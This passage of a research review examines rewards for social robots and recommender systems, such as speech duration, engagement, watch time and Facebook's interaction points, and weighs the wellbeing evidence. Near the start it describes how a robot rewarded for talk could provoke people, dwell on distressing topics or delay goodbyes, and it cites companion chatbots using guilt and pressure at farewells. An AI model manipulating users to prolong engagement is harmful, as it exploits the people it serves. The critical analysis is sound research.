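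That assumption suits a caller who wants a phone number, but it doesn't transfer easily to coaching. The restaurant system combines its penalty for each turn with a large reward for success, whereas a coaching robot has no comparable moment when it can record that someone's wellbeing has improved. With only the penalty, the robot would again do best by ending the conversation at once.

### Other routes to longer speech

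A robot could get more speech from someone in ways other than asking for one episode after another. Which of these it could learn depends on what its policy controls.

| Route to longer speech | What the policy would have to control |
|---|---|
| Asking for one new episode after another | VITA's three actions |
| Making the coachee repeat things | Requests for repetition, or the wording of questions |
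| Leaving longer silences for the coachee to fill | The timing of its replies |
| Asking provocative questions | The wording or the topic |
| Returning to distressing subjects | The topic, based on what the coachee has said |
| Delaying a goodbye | The wording, and when the session ends |

A robot that mishears gets more speech because the person has to repeat themselves. VITA's policy could not have learned to ask for repetition because it had no action for doing so. Recognition errors could still raise the reward, and the learning procedure would credit whichever action came before the repeated answer.

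The sample conversation contains mild repetition. After the summary, the robot asks the coachee to explain again how rest will help with work. The 17 words of the answer count the same as any others in VITA's formula. But the policy didn't control the wording, so it could not have learned to produce such exchanges.

A robot rewarded for speech could earn points when a user complains. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a simulated travel service that asks twice when the user wants to travel, and the user protests, "You already knew that!" The standard reward for that turn was −1, the same as for a useful question. The researchers' alternative reward included a penalty for repetition and was −2.5 for a similar exchange. If the system were rewarded for speech duration, it would earn points for the user's protest, and more points for a longer one.

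Leaving longer silences is a less worrying way to keep people talking. If a robot waits another two seconds before replying, as patient listeners do, the coachee may say something they would otherwise have kept back. But the reward would also favour waiting when the coachee had finished and felt awkward, as long as they said something to fill the gap.

A robot would need control over its wording to ask provocative questions. If it suggests that a coachee overreacted to a colleague's remark, the coachee may defend themselves at length. An annoyed coachee is likely to frown, which would lower the valence score, but a long enough answer would make up for the loss.

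Some companion chatbots already respond to a goodbye in ways that could prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to play the user on apps including Replika and Character.ai, and identified six manipulative tactics in the characters' responses to farewells. These included implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user with questions. A chatbot that can word its replies freely can use such tactics, but the study doesn't show that a reward for longer conversations produced them. A language model could also have picked them up from fiction or from instructions written by the company.

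Returning to distressing subjects may be the most effective way to keep people talking, since many people have more to say about a quarrel or a loss than about a pleasant yoga class. VITA's policy had no access to the coachee's words, so it could at most have learned that follow-up questions drew more speech in one exercise than in another. A policy that read the transcript and chose the topic could learn which subjects a particular person finds hard to stop talking about. The harm this would do depends on how going over distress affects people, which psychologists study as rumination.

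## Whether talking longer goes with feeling better

Talking more could make someone feel worse if they are ruminating, but people also confide in friends and counsellors because it seems to help them. Talkative people may feel better than quiet people, and the same person may feel better after sessions in which they talked more. Neither correlation would be enough to justify rewarding speech duration, because the reward is justified only if getting a person to talk more makes them feel better than they would have otherwise.

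An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. Ana speaks for 50 seconds per reply in one session and 70 in the next, and afterwards rates her mood 7 and then 6 out of 10. Ben speaks for 10 seconds and then 30, and rates his mood 4 and then 3. Ana talks more than Ben and is happier, but both feel worse after the session in which they talked more. Since a robot can only change how much Ben talks, the relevant comparison is between his own sessions. In this example, getting him to talk more would be a bad idea.

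Even if both had felt better after the longer session, that wouldn't show that talking longer made them feel better, because people who already feel good may talk more.

### Talkative people in everyday life

The evidence that people who talk more feel better comes mainly from recordings of daily life. For *Eavesdropping on Happiness* (2010), Mehl, Vazire and colleagues had 79 students carry a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days. Students who spent more of the sampled time talking to others tended to have higher wellbeing (r = 0.31). The correlation with wellbeing was 0.28 for substantive conversation and −0.33 for small talk.

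Milek and colleagues (2018) pooled these students with three samples of adults in *"Eavesdropping on Happiness" Revisited*, for a total of 486 people. Life satisfaction was still moderately associated with time in conversation and with substantive conversation, but its link with small talk was no longer reliable. Small talk may not be bad for people, then, but there is no sign that it does them good, and a reward for speech duration treats it the same as substantive conversation.

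In *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?* (Sun, Harris and Vazire, 2020), 256 students reported their happiness and sense of connection four times a day for a week while recorders captured what they were doing. Students who interacted more felt better on average, and each student also felt better at times when they interacted more. This held whether the students or outside observers judged the amount of interaction.

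These results support the claim about talkative people fairly well and suggest that something similar holds from moment to moment. But much of the contrast is between having company and being alone, whereas a coachee is already in a conversation and the robot's reward depends on whether their reply lasts 20 seconds or 40. The direction of causation is also unclear, since cheerful people may seek out more company and receive more invitations.

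### Experiments on emotional disclosure

Experiments can separate cause from effect, and psychologists have run many on disclosure, which means telling someone personal thoughts and feelings or writing them down. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) combined 146 randomised studies and found a small positive average effect across psychological, physical and other outcomes. The correlation between being asked to disclose and doing better was 0.075. That is a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the average person asked to disclose did better than roughly 56% of those who were not.

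A more recent meta-analysis, *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (Guo, 2023), combined 31 experiments with 4,012 participants and found a similar reduction in symptoms, of 0.12 standard deviations. The benefit appeared at later follow-ups, not immediately after the writing. A robot that measured mood only at the end of a session could miss such an effect.

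These experiments are good evidence that disclosure helps a little. They are much weaker evidence about length, because the usual comparison group writes for just as long about something neutral, such as how they spent the day. The benefit must therefore come from what people express. Frattaroli found larger effects in studies whose sessions lasted at least 15 minutes, which comes closest to showing that length helps. But those studies may also have differed in other ways, and having 15 minutes to explore a subject is different from being pressed by a listener to keep talking about it.

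Most participants in this research wrote rather than spoke. *Is Talking About an Emotional Experience Helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005) tested speech by asking some people to talk about an upsetting event and others to talk about something trivial. Talking about the event did not reduce its emotional impact any more than trivial talk did, although people who had talked about it said the conversation had done them more good. In the terms used for coaching robots, talking about the event improved satisfaction but not recovery, compared with trivial talk.

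Whether talking helps also depends on the subject. *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking About Life's Triumphs and Defeats* (Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof, 2006) compared writing, talking and private thinking. People who wrote or talked about their worst experience ended up more satisfied with life than people who only thought about it. For their happiest experience, the result was reversed. Analysis may be the reason, since in a further experiment people who analysed their happiest moments did worse than people who replayed them.

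This raises a concern about robots like VITA, whose follow-up questions invite people to analyse good memories. Telling a responsive listener may work differently, though. In the diary studies of *What Do You Do When Things Go Right?*, Gable, Reis and colleagues (2004) found that people felt more positive on days when they told others about something good. Even so, the concern is one more reason not to assume that a longer answer about a happy memory is a better one.

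### Ten conversations with Pepper

Research on disclosure to robots is closest to VITA's situation because it measures speech and mood in the same people over several weeks. Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, studied 34 people in Britain who were unpaid carers for a relative or friend. Each had ten video calls over five weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and answered three questions per call about everyday subjects such as work, money or friendships. An unseen experimenter chose Pepper's lines from a script, and the robot did not learn or receive a reward.

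| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of an answer | Rose by 2.78 seconds per session |
| Words in an answer | Rose by 6.64 per session |
| Mood (1 to 7) | Averaged 4.90 before a session and 5.24 after it |
| Loneliness (1 to 7) | Fell by 0.05 per session |
| Stress | 0.42 points lower at session 5, and 0.24 lower at session 10, than before the study |
| Burden of caring | No significant change |

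In the researchers' statistical model, a typical answer grew from about 20 seconds in the first session to about 45 in the tenth. If answer length drove the improvement in mood, that improvement should have grown too. The estimated gain did rise, from about 0.26 points in the first session to 0.44 in the last, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.233). With 34 people, the study could easily have missed a real but modest trend.

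The other measures do not track speech closely either. Loneliness fell steadily while answers lengthened, but any two measures that change steadily over five weeks will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Stress was lowest at the halfway point, even though the typical answer grew by another 14 seconds by the end. Participants also reported more acceptance of their situation, more positive ways of seeing it and less blame of others. These three results have p-values between 0.024 and 0.047, but the team tested nine such strategies, and none of the three would survive a standard correction for multiple tests.

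Laban and colleagues attribute the improvements to disclosure, but their study had no control group, so paid calls twice a week, a break from caregiving or the passage of time could also explain them. They also did not test whether a person's mood improved more after the sessions in which that person talked longer. The anonymised data are public, so another team could test this.

The caregiver study repeated an earlier one, which Powell, Laban and Cross (2025) describe in *A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots*. The earlier study randomly assigned 39 people to ten conversations with Pepper that either mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic or did not. According to Laban and colleagues' summary, people again disclosed more over time, reported better moods after the conversations and felt less lonely. The similar results make the pattern more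 likely to be real, but because the earlier study randomised the topic of conversation, it can't show what effect talking to the robot had, let alone talking longer.

Some participants in the earlier study grew attached to the robot. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (Laban, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) reports that they asked for extra meetings, and that many missed the robot or felt sad when the sessions ended. The caregivers showed a similar attachment. A person becoming dependent on a robot may well talk to it longer and feel better each time, so a mood score taken after each session would miss the dependence.

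### Going over problems with friends

Friends can keep each other talking in a way that seems to do harm. In *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, Rose (2002) coined the term co-rumination for excessive discussion of personal problems with a friend: going over the same problem repeatedly, speculating about it, dwelling on bad feelings and encouraging each other to continue. She surveyed 608 American schoolchildren between third and ninth grade and found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

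*Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 children of the same ages for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start had larger increases in depressive and anxiety symptoms, and also in friendship quality. Among boys, co-rumination predicted only the increase in friendship quality. Symptoms at the start also predicted more co-rumination later, so unhappy children may draw their friends into this kind of talk, which may then worsen their symptoms.

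This is strong evidence against assuming that more talk is always better, but the questionnaires measured a style of conversation, not speaking time. A child could talk about football for an hour without co-ruminating. Children talking to friends also differ from adults talking to a robot.

The parallel with a speech reward is still uncomfortable. Rose's definition includes encouraging someone to keep talking about a problem, and a speech reward would favour the same behaviour whenever problems draw the longest answers. The usual signs of a good relationship wouldn't reveal any harm, either. The caregivers rated Pepper as warmer and more comforting over time, but the girls who became more depressed also reported better friendships.

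In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) examined what 38 university students wrote to a chatbot coach during one week. They found rumination in five of the students and in fewer than 1% of messages. One student kept returning to a job interview that had gone badly and said it was interfering with studying.

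That low rate of rumination is mildly encouraging, but the coach steered students towards setting practical goals, and the team had excluded anyone with more severe symptoms of depression. The students' messages averaged about six words, and Shah and colleagues did not relate message length to wellbeing. We therefore can't tell from this study how often people would ruminate with a system rewarded for longer answers. Shah and colleagues also warn that rumination can matter even when it is rare.

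### Silence in therapy

A client's silence may be a useful part of a psychotherapy session. For *Sounds of Silence in Psychotherapy*, Levitt (2001) interviewed clients about their pauses and sorted the pauses by what the clients had been doing. During some, they were feeling an emotion, reflecting on what they had just said or looking for the right words. During others, they had withdrawn from a painful subject or were worrying about the therapist's reaction.

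A microphone records the same silence whether a client has stopped to think or lost interest, so VITA's reward would score the thinking client no higher unless the thinking led to a longer answer or a happier face. Levitt's work shows why talk time is a doubtful measure of progress, but it rests on clients' own accounts and doesn't establish how much silence is good for people or whether clients who talk for more of the session recover better. People may also have been thinking during the longer silences in the scripted coaching robots' hardest exercise.

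### Robots that get people to talk more

A robot can make people say more. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) recruited 65 adults and analysed data from 60, with 20 randomly assigned to each of three versions of a robot. All three versions asked the same nine increasingly personal questions, including one about the participant's most terrible memory. The first version only asked the questions. The second also responded briefly while the person was speaking, with phrases such as "oh wow!" or "oh no...". The third did the same and, after each answer, used a language model to reflect back what the person had said and felt.

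| Median result | Questions only | With brief responses | With active listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of utterances | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Closeness to the robot (out of 7) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

People produced about two and a half times as many utterances with the active listener as with the robot that only asked questions (p = 0.025), and they rated the active listener higher for listening. But they felt no closer to it, enjoyed the conversation no more and did not rate its empathy significantly higher. The main test showed no significant difference in how much they revealed about themselves, although a test for a steady trend across the three versions showed small increases in the information and feelings they shared.

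Tran and colleagues did not measure mood or wellbeing, so their experiment shows that a robot's behaviour can increase how much people speak, but not whether the extra speech helped them. It also complicates the idea that summaries stop conversation, because people still said a great deal to the active listener, which was instructed to paraphrase and not to ask questions in these responses. However, most of the increase may have come from the brief responses, since the two listening robots did not differ significantly.

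Xiang and Kikuchi (2026), in *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, measured wellbeing. Eighteen Japanese adults aged 62 to 90 had a five- to ten-minute conversation once a week for six weeks, either with a person or with RoBoHoN, a robot less than 20 cm tall. In the last four weeks they described an everyday worry, and the person or robot encouraged them with either an offer of specific help, such as looking something up, or a distraction, such as suggesting a warm bath. The researchers chose these two kinds of encouragement because people in an earlier survey had rated offers of help as more encouraging.

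| Partner and encouragement | People | Change in WHO-5 (0 to 25) | Change in life satisfaction (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, offer of help | 4 | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Person, distraction | 4 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Robot, offer of help | 5 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Robot, distraction | 5 | +1.4 | +2.0 |

Average scores rose in every group, and 15 of the 18 participants said the conversations contributed to changes in their wellbeing. Many had rarely told anyone about these worries, often because they didn't want to be a burden, and several said that putting a worry into words helped them see it differently. This is the most favourable account of talking to a robot among these studies, and it sounds plausible.

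These results are weak evidence, though. The largest gain, 4.2 points, was in the group with the lowest starting score, and one person's 10-point rise accounted for nearly half of it. Xiang and Kikuchi ran no significance tests on their small sample, had no comparison group that went without conversations, and didn't report how long anyone spoke. Every conversation followed the same sequence of turns, so neither the people nor the robot were trying to prolong it, and any benefit came from a few minutes of talk a week.

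There is therefore very little direct support for the claim that a robot's reward depends on, that getting a person to talk more makes them feel better. The disclosure experiments varied what people expressed and measured how they felt, usually without varying how long they spent on it. Tran and colleagues varied how much people said but didn't measure how they felt. None of these experiments measured wellbeing after varying how long people spoke while keeping the subject and listener the same.

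Even if such an experiment found a benefit, the result would apply only to the method the researchers used to get people to talk. Attentive listening may make people both talk longer and feel better, but that wouldn't show that a robot helps people when it provokes them into giving equally long answers.

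## Robots that learned different behaviour from different rewards

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters by giving one robot three different rewards in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot, called Sota, is 28 cm tall and looks like a child. It stood next to the mall's floor map for 12 days, giving directions and chatting with passers-by. A language model wrote its replies, and the robot learned only which of six speaking styles to use. Each style combined a slow, normal or fast pace with either concise or detailed replies.

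Each reward was a yes or no given at the end of an encounter. Under the rating reward, an encounter succeeded if the visitor rated their satisfaction at least 6 out of 7. The team set the threshold that high because visitors in its earlier studies had rated generously. Under the closing reward, an encounter succeeded if the conversation ended properly, with thanks or a goodbye. Under the turn reward, it succeeded if the visitor spoke at least twice. Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet. Three of the researchers watched the robot's camera and decided the other two rewards by majority vote.

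### Thompson sampling

The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates are unknown. The robot kept a Beta distribution for each style, which is a curve showing how plausible each success rate is given the results so far. Its two parameters, α and β, commonly start at 1. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The mean of the distribution is α / (α + β).

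Before each encounter, the robot draws a random number from each style's curve and uses the style with the highest number. A style with few tries has a wide curve, so its number is sometimes high enough for the robot to try it again. As results accumulate, the curves narrow and the robot settles on the styles that have done best.

Song and colleagues planned five tries of each style before the robot began choosing for itself. Under the closing reward, normal-speed concise speech succeeded in four of its five tries and fast detailed speech in none. If both parameters started at 1, the first style has an average of 5/7, or 0.71, and the second 1/7, or 0.14. If the robot were choosing between only these two, it would pick fast detailed speech less than 1% of the time. Five failed tries are therefore enough for the robot to almost abandon a style, after which it collects little evidence that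 could correct the mistake.

### What each reward taught

The robot had 480 encounters under each of the first two rewards and 467 under the turn reward. The table gives each style's success rate and the number of times the robot used it.

| Speaking style | Rating of 6 or 7 | Proper closing | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% of 44 | 33.3% of 96 | 59.6% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25.0% of 8 |
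| Normal, concise | 63.3% of 98 | 39.2% of 148 | 55.6% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% of 240 | 36.2% of 105 | 50.0% of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% of 16 | 38.6% of 114 | 44.4% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 59.8% of 117 |

Under the rating reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. Under the closing reward, four styles had similar success rates, so the robot mainly learned to avoid the other two. Under the turn reward, it favoured two very different styles, slow concise speech and fast detailed speech, which had almost identical success rates. The sharpest contrast was in fast detailed speech, which the robot used in a quarter of encounters under the turn reward and in fewer than 2% under the closing reward.

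Song and colleagues suggest that normal speed is comfortable to listen to, and that detailed answers prevent a proper closing by raising new subjects. Slow, brief speech may leave visitors room to ask questions, while fast, detailed speech may give them more to ask about. These explanations are guesses, because the team didn't study why visitors replied or left. The idea that detail prevents a proper closing also fits the results poorly, since normal-speed detailed speech reached one almost as often as the best style.

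The team mainly advises choosing a reward that matches the operator's goal, because the reward affects the robot's behaviour more than fine-tuning its settings does. The team also recommends adapting the robot's behaviour to the situation, for instance by having it speak differently to people who are alone, but the evidence for particular adaptations is weak. Across three statistical models, the team estimated 114 effects of style and situation. Ten were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about six.

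### When the robot picked styles at random

The team also ran the robot for 450 encounters with randomly chosen styles. Each style has the same number of tries under all three measures, so the researchers appear to have scored the same encounters on all three.

| Speaking style | Tries | Rating of 6 or 7 | Proper closing | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 74 | 41.9% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
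| Slow, detailed | 72 | 40.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 78 | 62.8% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 76 | 56.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 76 | 73.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 74 | 71.6% | 47.3% | 75.7% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the first table. Fast detailed speech led to a proper closing in 35 of 74 tries, compared with none of eight in the first table. Visitors gave their best ratings to fast speech rather than normal speed. The two fast styles ranked first and second on all three measures, so a robot learning from these encounters would have learned to speak fast whichever reward it had.

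Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because most of the random encounters took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays. Differences between holiday and weekday visitors could well explain part of the gap. If fast, detailed speech also led to a closing 47% of the time on weekdays, eight failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But they would happen 10% of the time if the true rate were 25%, so the zero in the first table doesn't mean the style can't work.

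There is also no sign that learning earned the robot more reward. With learning, it succeeded in 57% of encounters under the rating reward, 36% under the closing reward and 57% under the turn reward, compared with 58%, 37% and 58% with random styles. Holiday visitors may have been easier to please, which could hide a benefit from learning on weekdays.

Another problem with attributing the robot's different habits to its rewards is that the team ran each reward only once, with two conditions at a time on different floors of the mall. The runs therefore also differed in their visitors and in the luck of the first few tries, and a second run with the same reward might have led the robot to favour a different behaviour. The experiment clearly shows that the robot's speaking habits diverged, but it is weaker evidence that the rewards caused this. Repeating each reward several times would help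 to settle the question.

None of the three rewards measured whether visitors found the shop they were looking for, although giving directions was the robot's main task. The team didn't measure wellbeing either, so the experiment can't show which reward was best for visitors.

### Attention and approval as rewards

Several earlier robots learned from signs of engagement or enjoyment. In *Autonomous Storytelling for Social Robot with Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe a joke-telling robot that learned from its audience's voices and smiles, and a robotic teddy bear whose reward depended on detecting children's faces and where they were looking. In its survey of robots for autism therapy, *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022) describes one that learned to maximise a child's engagement and emotional valence during a game, a reward close to VITA's combination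 of speech and facial valence.

Zhang and colleagues instead let listeners decide what to reward. Twenty students acted out being happy, sad, surprised or neutral while a tabletop robot called Haru told them stories. The students approved or disapproved of each attempt, which gave Haru a reward of +1 or −1, and Haru learned which type of story to tell for each mood and how to tell it. Students acting sad tended to train it to tell sad stories, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to want cheering up.

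A robot rewarded for smiles would probably have learned to tell comedies instead. It's unclear which would be better for a sad listener, and the study couldn't test this because the students were only pretending to be sad. Rewarding approval teaches the robot what listeners ask for, which may or may not improve their mood.

### A memory game with three rewards

*Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2024) combines engagement with a measure of how well the person is doing. The researchers used QTrobot, the same robot model as VITA, for a game that they eventually want to use with autistic children. The robot speaks a list of three, five or seven emotion words, and the player repeats it by tapping pictures on a tablet. The robot then either chooses the length of the next list or keeps the length the same and offers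 encouragement or a challenge.

A correct answer earned a performance score of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the length of the list, and a mistake earned −1. Software estimated engagement, on a scale from −1 to 1, from the player's head, face and gaze. The team compared three rewards: performance alone, 3 times engagement, and the sum of the two.

With a weight of 3, engagement can outweigh the result of the game. If a player makes a mistake with an engagement score of 0.7, the robot's reward is −1 + 2.1 = 1.1. If a player gets a short list right with an engagement score of −0.4, the reward is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The robot therefore gets more reward when an attentive player makes a mistake than when a player who seems to be looking elsewhere answers correctly.

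Stolarz and colleagues tested the rewards on simulated players built from the recorded games of 20 adults. They divided the adults into two groups that played about equally well but differed in measured engagement. Rewarding engagement alone led to the worst game performance. For the less engaged group, the mixed reward produced more engagement than rewarding engagement alone, and rewarding performance alone produced the least. For the more engaged group, all three rewards led to similar engagement.

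The engagement score was unreliable. The software tended to give low scores to people who sat too far away, even if they were looking at the robot. It could also count players as disengaged when they closed their eyes and concentrated hard on memorising the words, so a robot trained on this score could learn to discourage a good way of remembering a list. *Personalized Behaviour Models* raises a similar concern about autistic children. They often have difficulty expressing emotions, so a robot that learns from its estimate of their feelings may learn the wrong behaviour.

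The performance score had a flaw too. Players usually managed five words but often failed at seven, so the robot kept choosing five, which the researchers thought would become boring. They tried doubling the score for correct answers, and then squaring it. Suppose a player succeeds with five words 80% of the time and with seven words 45% of the time (the percentages are invented). Leaving engagement aside, the average rewards are then:

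| Score for a correct answer | Five words | Seven words |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2 or 3) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Doubled (4 or 6) | 3.0 | 2.15 |
| Squared (4 or 9) | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Only squaring makes the robot prefer seven words for this player. In the simulations, doubling made the robot choose seven words slightly more often, while squaring combined with a higher weight on engagement made it choose them much more often. For the more engaged group, the harder game didn't necessarily improve performance or engagement.

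The team also tried the game with six real adults, but did not use them to compare the three rewards. The differences between rewards therefore come from simulated players who couldn't get bored or improve with practice.

### A storytelling robot that measured learning

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, tested a mixed reward in a study of 67 children and measured what the children learned. The children were aged four to six and were bilingual or still learning English. In six to eight weekly sessions, a furry robot called Tega told 44 of them stories from picture books, asked questions and invited them to retell each story. The robot learned which books to choose for 22 of these children and followed a fixed programme for the other 22. The remaining 23 children had no robot.

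The reward gave equal weight to engagement and learning:

R = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score depended on whether the child answered the robot's question and how animated their face was compared with their own usual range. It ranged from 25 to 100 if the child answered and from −100 to −25 if not. The learning score depended on which phrases from the story the child used when retelling it. It was −100 if the child used none, 0 for familiar words in simple sentences, and up to 100 for new words in sentences at or above the child's level.

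Park and colleagues included engagement in the reward to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest book. A child who can't follow a difficult story may stop answering and remember nothing, which can bring the reward down to −100. The learning half of the reward also limits what the robot can gain by only exciting the child. If a very animated child answers a question but uses none of the story's phrases afterwards, the two halves cancel out and the reward is 0.

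But the reward keeps rising as the child gets more excited. A very animated child who repeats familiar words in simple sentences earns the robot 50, while a calm child who uses a new word in a simple sentence earns it 12.5 + 25 = 37.5. The robot would choose behaviour that leads to the first result, even though the second child has learned more.

The children took a multiple-choice test on 25 unfamiliar words from the stories before and after the programme. Afterwards, children with the adaptive robot got 49% right, compared with 39% for those with the fixed programme and 25%, the score expected from guessing, for those with no robot. The adaptive group got about two and a half more words right than the fixed group (p = 0.028). This is good evidence that choosing books for each child helped, especially as the test was separate from the reward.

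Park and colleagues tried only one weighting, so their result doesn't show that rewarding engagement helped. A reward for learning alone might have done just as well. The robot's policies were still changing when the study ended, after an average of about 423 story sentences per child. VITA's policies had far less data to learn from.

The team reports that children with the adaptive robot were more engaged. The team based this on the children leaning forward more and having higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. But the children also leaned back more, so they may simply have moved more. Their skin conductance was already higher during the opening chat, which was the same for both groups. They may have been looking forward to the story, but they may also have been more excitable to begin with.

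### Engagement as a precondition of benefit

The best argument for rewarding engagement is that people don't benefit from a robot they ignore. A child who stops listening to a story won't learn the words in it, and people who quit a programme after one session miss the rest of it.

This argument supports ensuring a minimum level of engagement, not maximising it. Suppose a coachee needs about 20 seconds to describe a good memory properly. A reward based on this argument would rise with speech duration up to 20 seconds and then stay level, so a gentle question that draws 25 seconds of speech would earn the same as a provocative one that draws 90. If the robot received a point for every second, the provocative question would earn more than three times as much.

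Once the minimum is met, the robot needs another measure to choose between actions, such as the learning score in the storytelling study. Without one, it can learn only to keep people involved. The right minimum is also hard to set because one coachee can describe a memory in ten seconds and another needs a minute. Designers could impose the minimum as a constraint on the robot's behaviour instead of including it in the reward.

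The simulated memory game fits this picture fairly well, because adding engagement to the reward raised engagement only in the group where it was low. But that group played about as well as the other, so either its members were already engaged enough for the game or the software had underestimated their engagement. Either way, they did not need the robot to do more to engage them.

Maximising engagement is easier to justify when the engagement is itself the practice. Park and colleagues note that young children need to use language actively to learn it, so a child who talks more gets more practice. Even so, Park and colleagues rewarded new words and harder sentences, not minutes of speech. The case is weaker for wellbeing coaching, where talking is a way of working on something else and people can practise a skill like gratitude in silence.

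Some researchers argue that engagement can be too high. *Social Engagement in Children-Robot Interaction Over Multiple Sessions*, a master's thesis by Kostakonti (2024), describes work by Nasir and colleagues that questions whether the most engaged learners learn the most. They propose aiming for "productive engagement", the level at which people learn best. For instance, a child delighted by a robot's dancing might pay less attention to the lesson.

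Kostakonti's own experiment suggests that extra efforts to engage people may have only a temporary benefit. She had 55 university students discuss personal values with a robot twice. For some, the robot used techniques to increase engagement, including feedback and references to what they had said before. These students gave more reflective arguments than the others in the first conversation, but the two groups did equally well in the second.

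VITA's coachees volunteered for the programme and answered the robot's questions week after week, so most of them probably spoke enough from the start to meet any reasonable minimum. For them, the speech part of the reward would mostly have encouraged talk beyond that minimum, which the argument from engagement does not justify.

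## Recommender systems trained on watching and reacting

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, have learned from engagement on a far larger scale than social robots have. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms chooses videos. For each candidate video, the system predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it. It combines these predictions into a weighted score and shows the user the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos. The platform sets the weights according to its business goals.

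Like VITA's sum of speech duration and facial valence, the score determines which behaviour the system favours. YouTube and Facebook have both changed what their systems favour and said the change would serve users better.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. People click before they have seen the video, so a click shows only that the title and thumbnail appealed to them. Some uploaders took advantage of this. In 2012, YouTube changed its suggestions over a few months to favour videos that kept people watching, and it joked about "cleavage thumbnails" when it explained the change in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It reported the change that August, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*, and made a similar one to search in October.

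The new measure included the videos a person watched afterwards as well as the one they had clicked on. An invented example shows what this cured and what it allowed. Suppose YouTube suggests each of three videos to 1,000 people:

| Video | Clicks | Average viewing that follows | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull video with a misleading thumbnail | 100 | 15 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Useful tutorial | 40 | 5 minutes | 200 minutes |
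| Video that starts a late-night binge | 40 | 30 minutes | 1,200 minutes |

Ranking by clicks favours the video with the misleading thumbnail. Ranking by watch time puts that video last, which is an improvement, but it puts the binge far above the tutorial, even if the people who binged regret staying up.

YouTube argued for maximising watch time on the grounds that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. It also gave commercial reasons, including more revenue for its partners and the several hours a day that households still spent watching television. Views fell by 20% immediately after the change, according to YouTube's later account, while total watch time rose. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's claim that watch time then grew by 50% a year. These figures don't show that viewers were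 happier.

The later account concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". Its author recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and uses their ratings to estimate "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. The ratings should help identify videos that people finish and then regret. But each rating covers only one video, so a viewer could give five stars to each of 20 videos and still regret spending the evening on them.

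YouTube also had to restrict some material directly. In 2019 it began recommending less borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says that Americans' watch time for recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% that year. The drop suggests that the existing signals had not kept these videos out of people's recommendations.

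### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

When Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", he cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about can be good for wellbeing, while passively reading or watching may be less so. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. It was meant to avoid the fault in YouTube's watch-time measure, which rewarded the system for keeping people watching.

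A computer can't easily tell whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook used another proxy, an internal point system. The Wall Street Journal published it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

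Ignoring that adjustment, suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 5 significant comments, and a post insulting a politician gets 10 likes, 20 angry faces and 15 significant comments. The photo earns 100 + 150 = 250 points and the political post earns 10 + 100 + 450 = 560. Most of the difference comes from the comments, which score the same whether people are congratulating each other or quarrelling.

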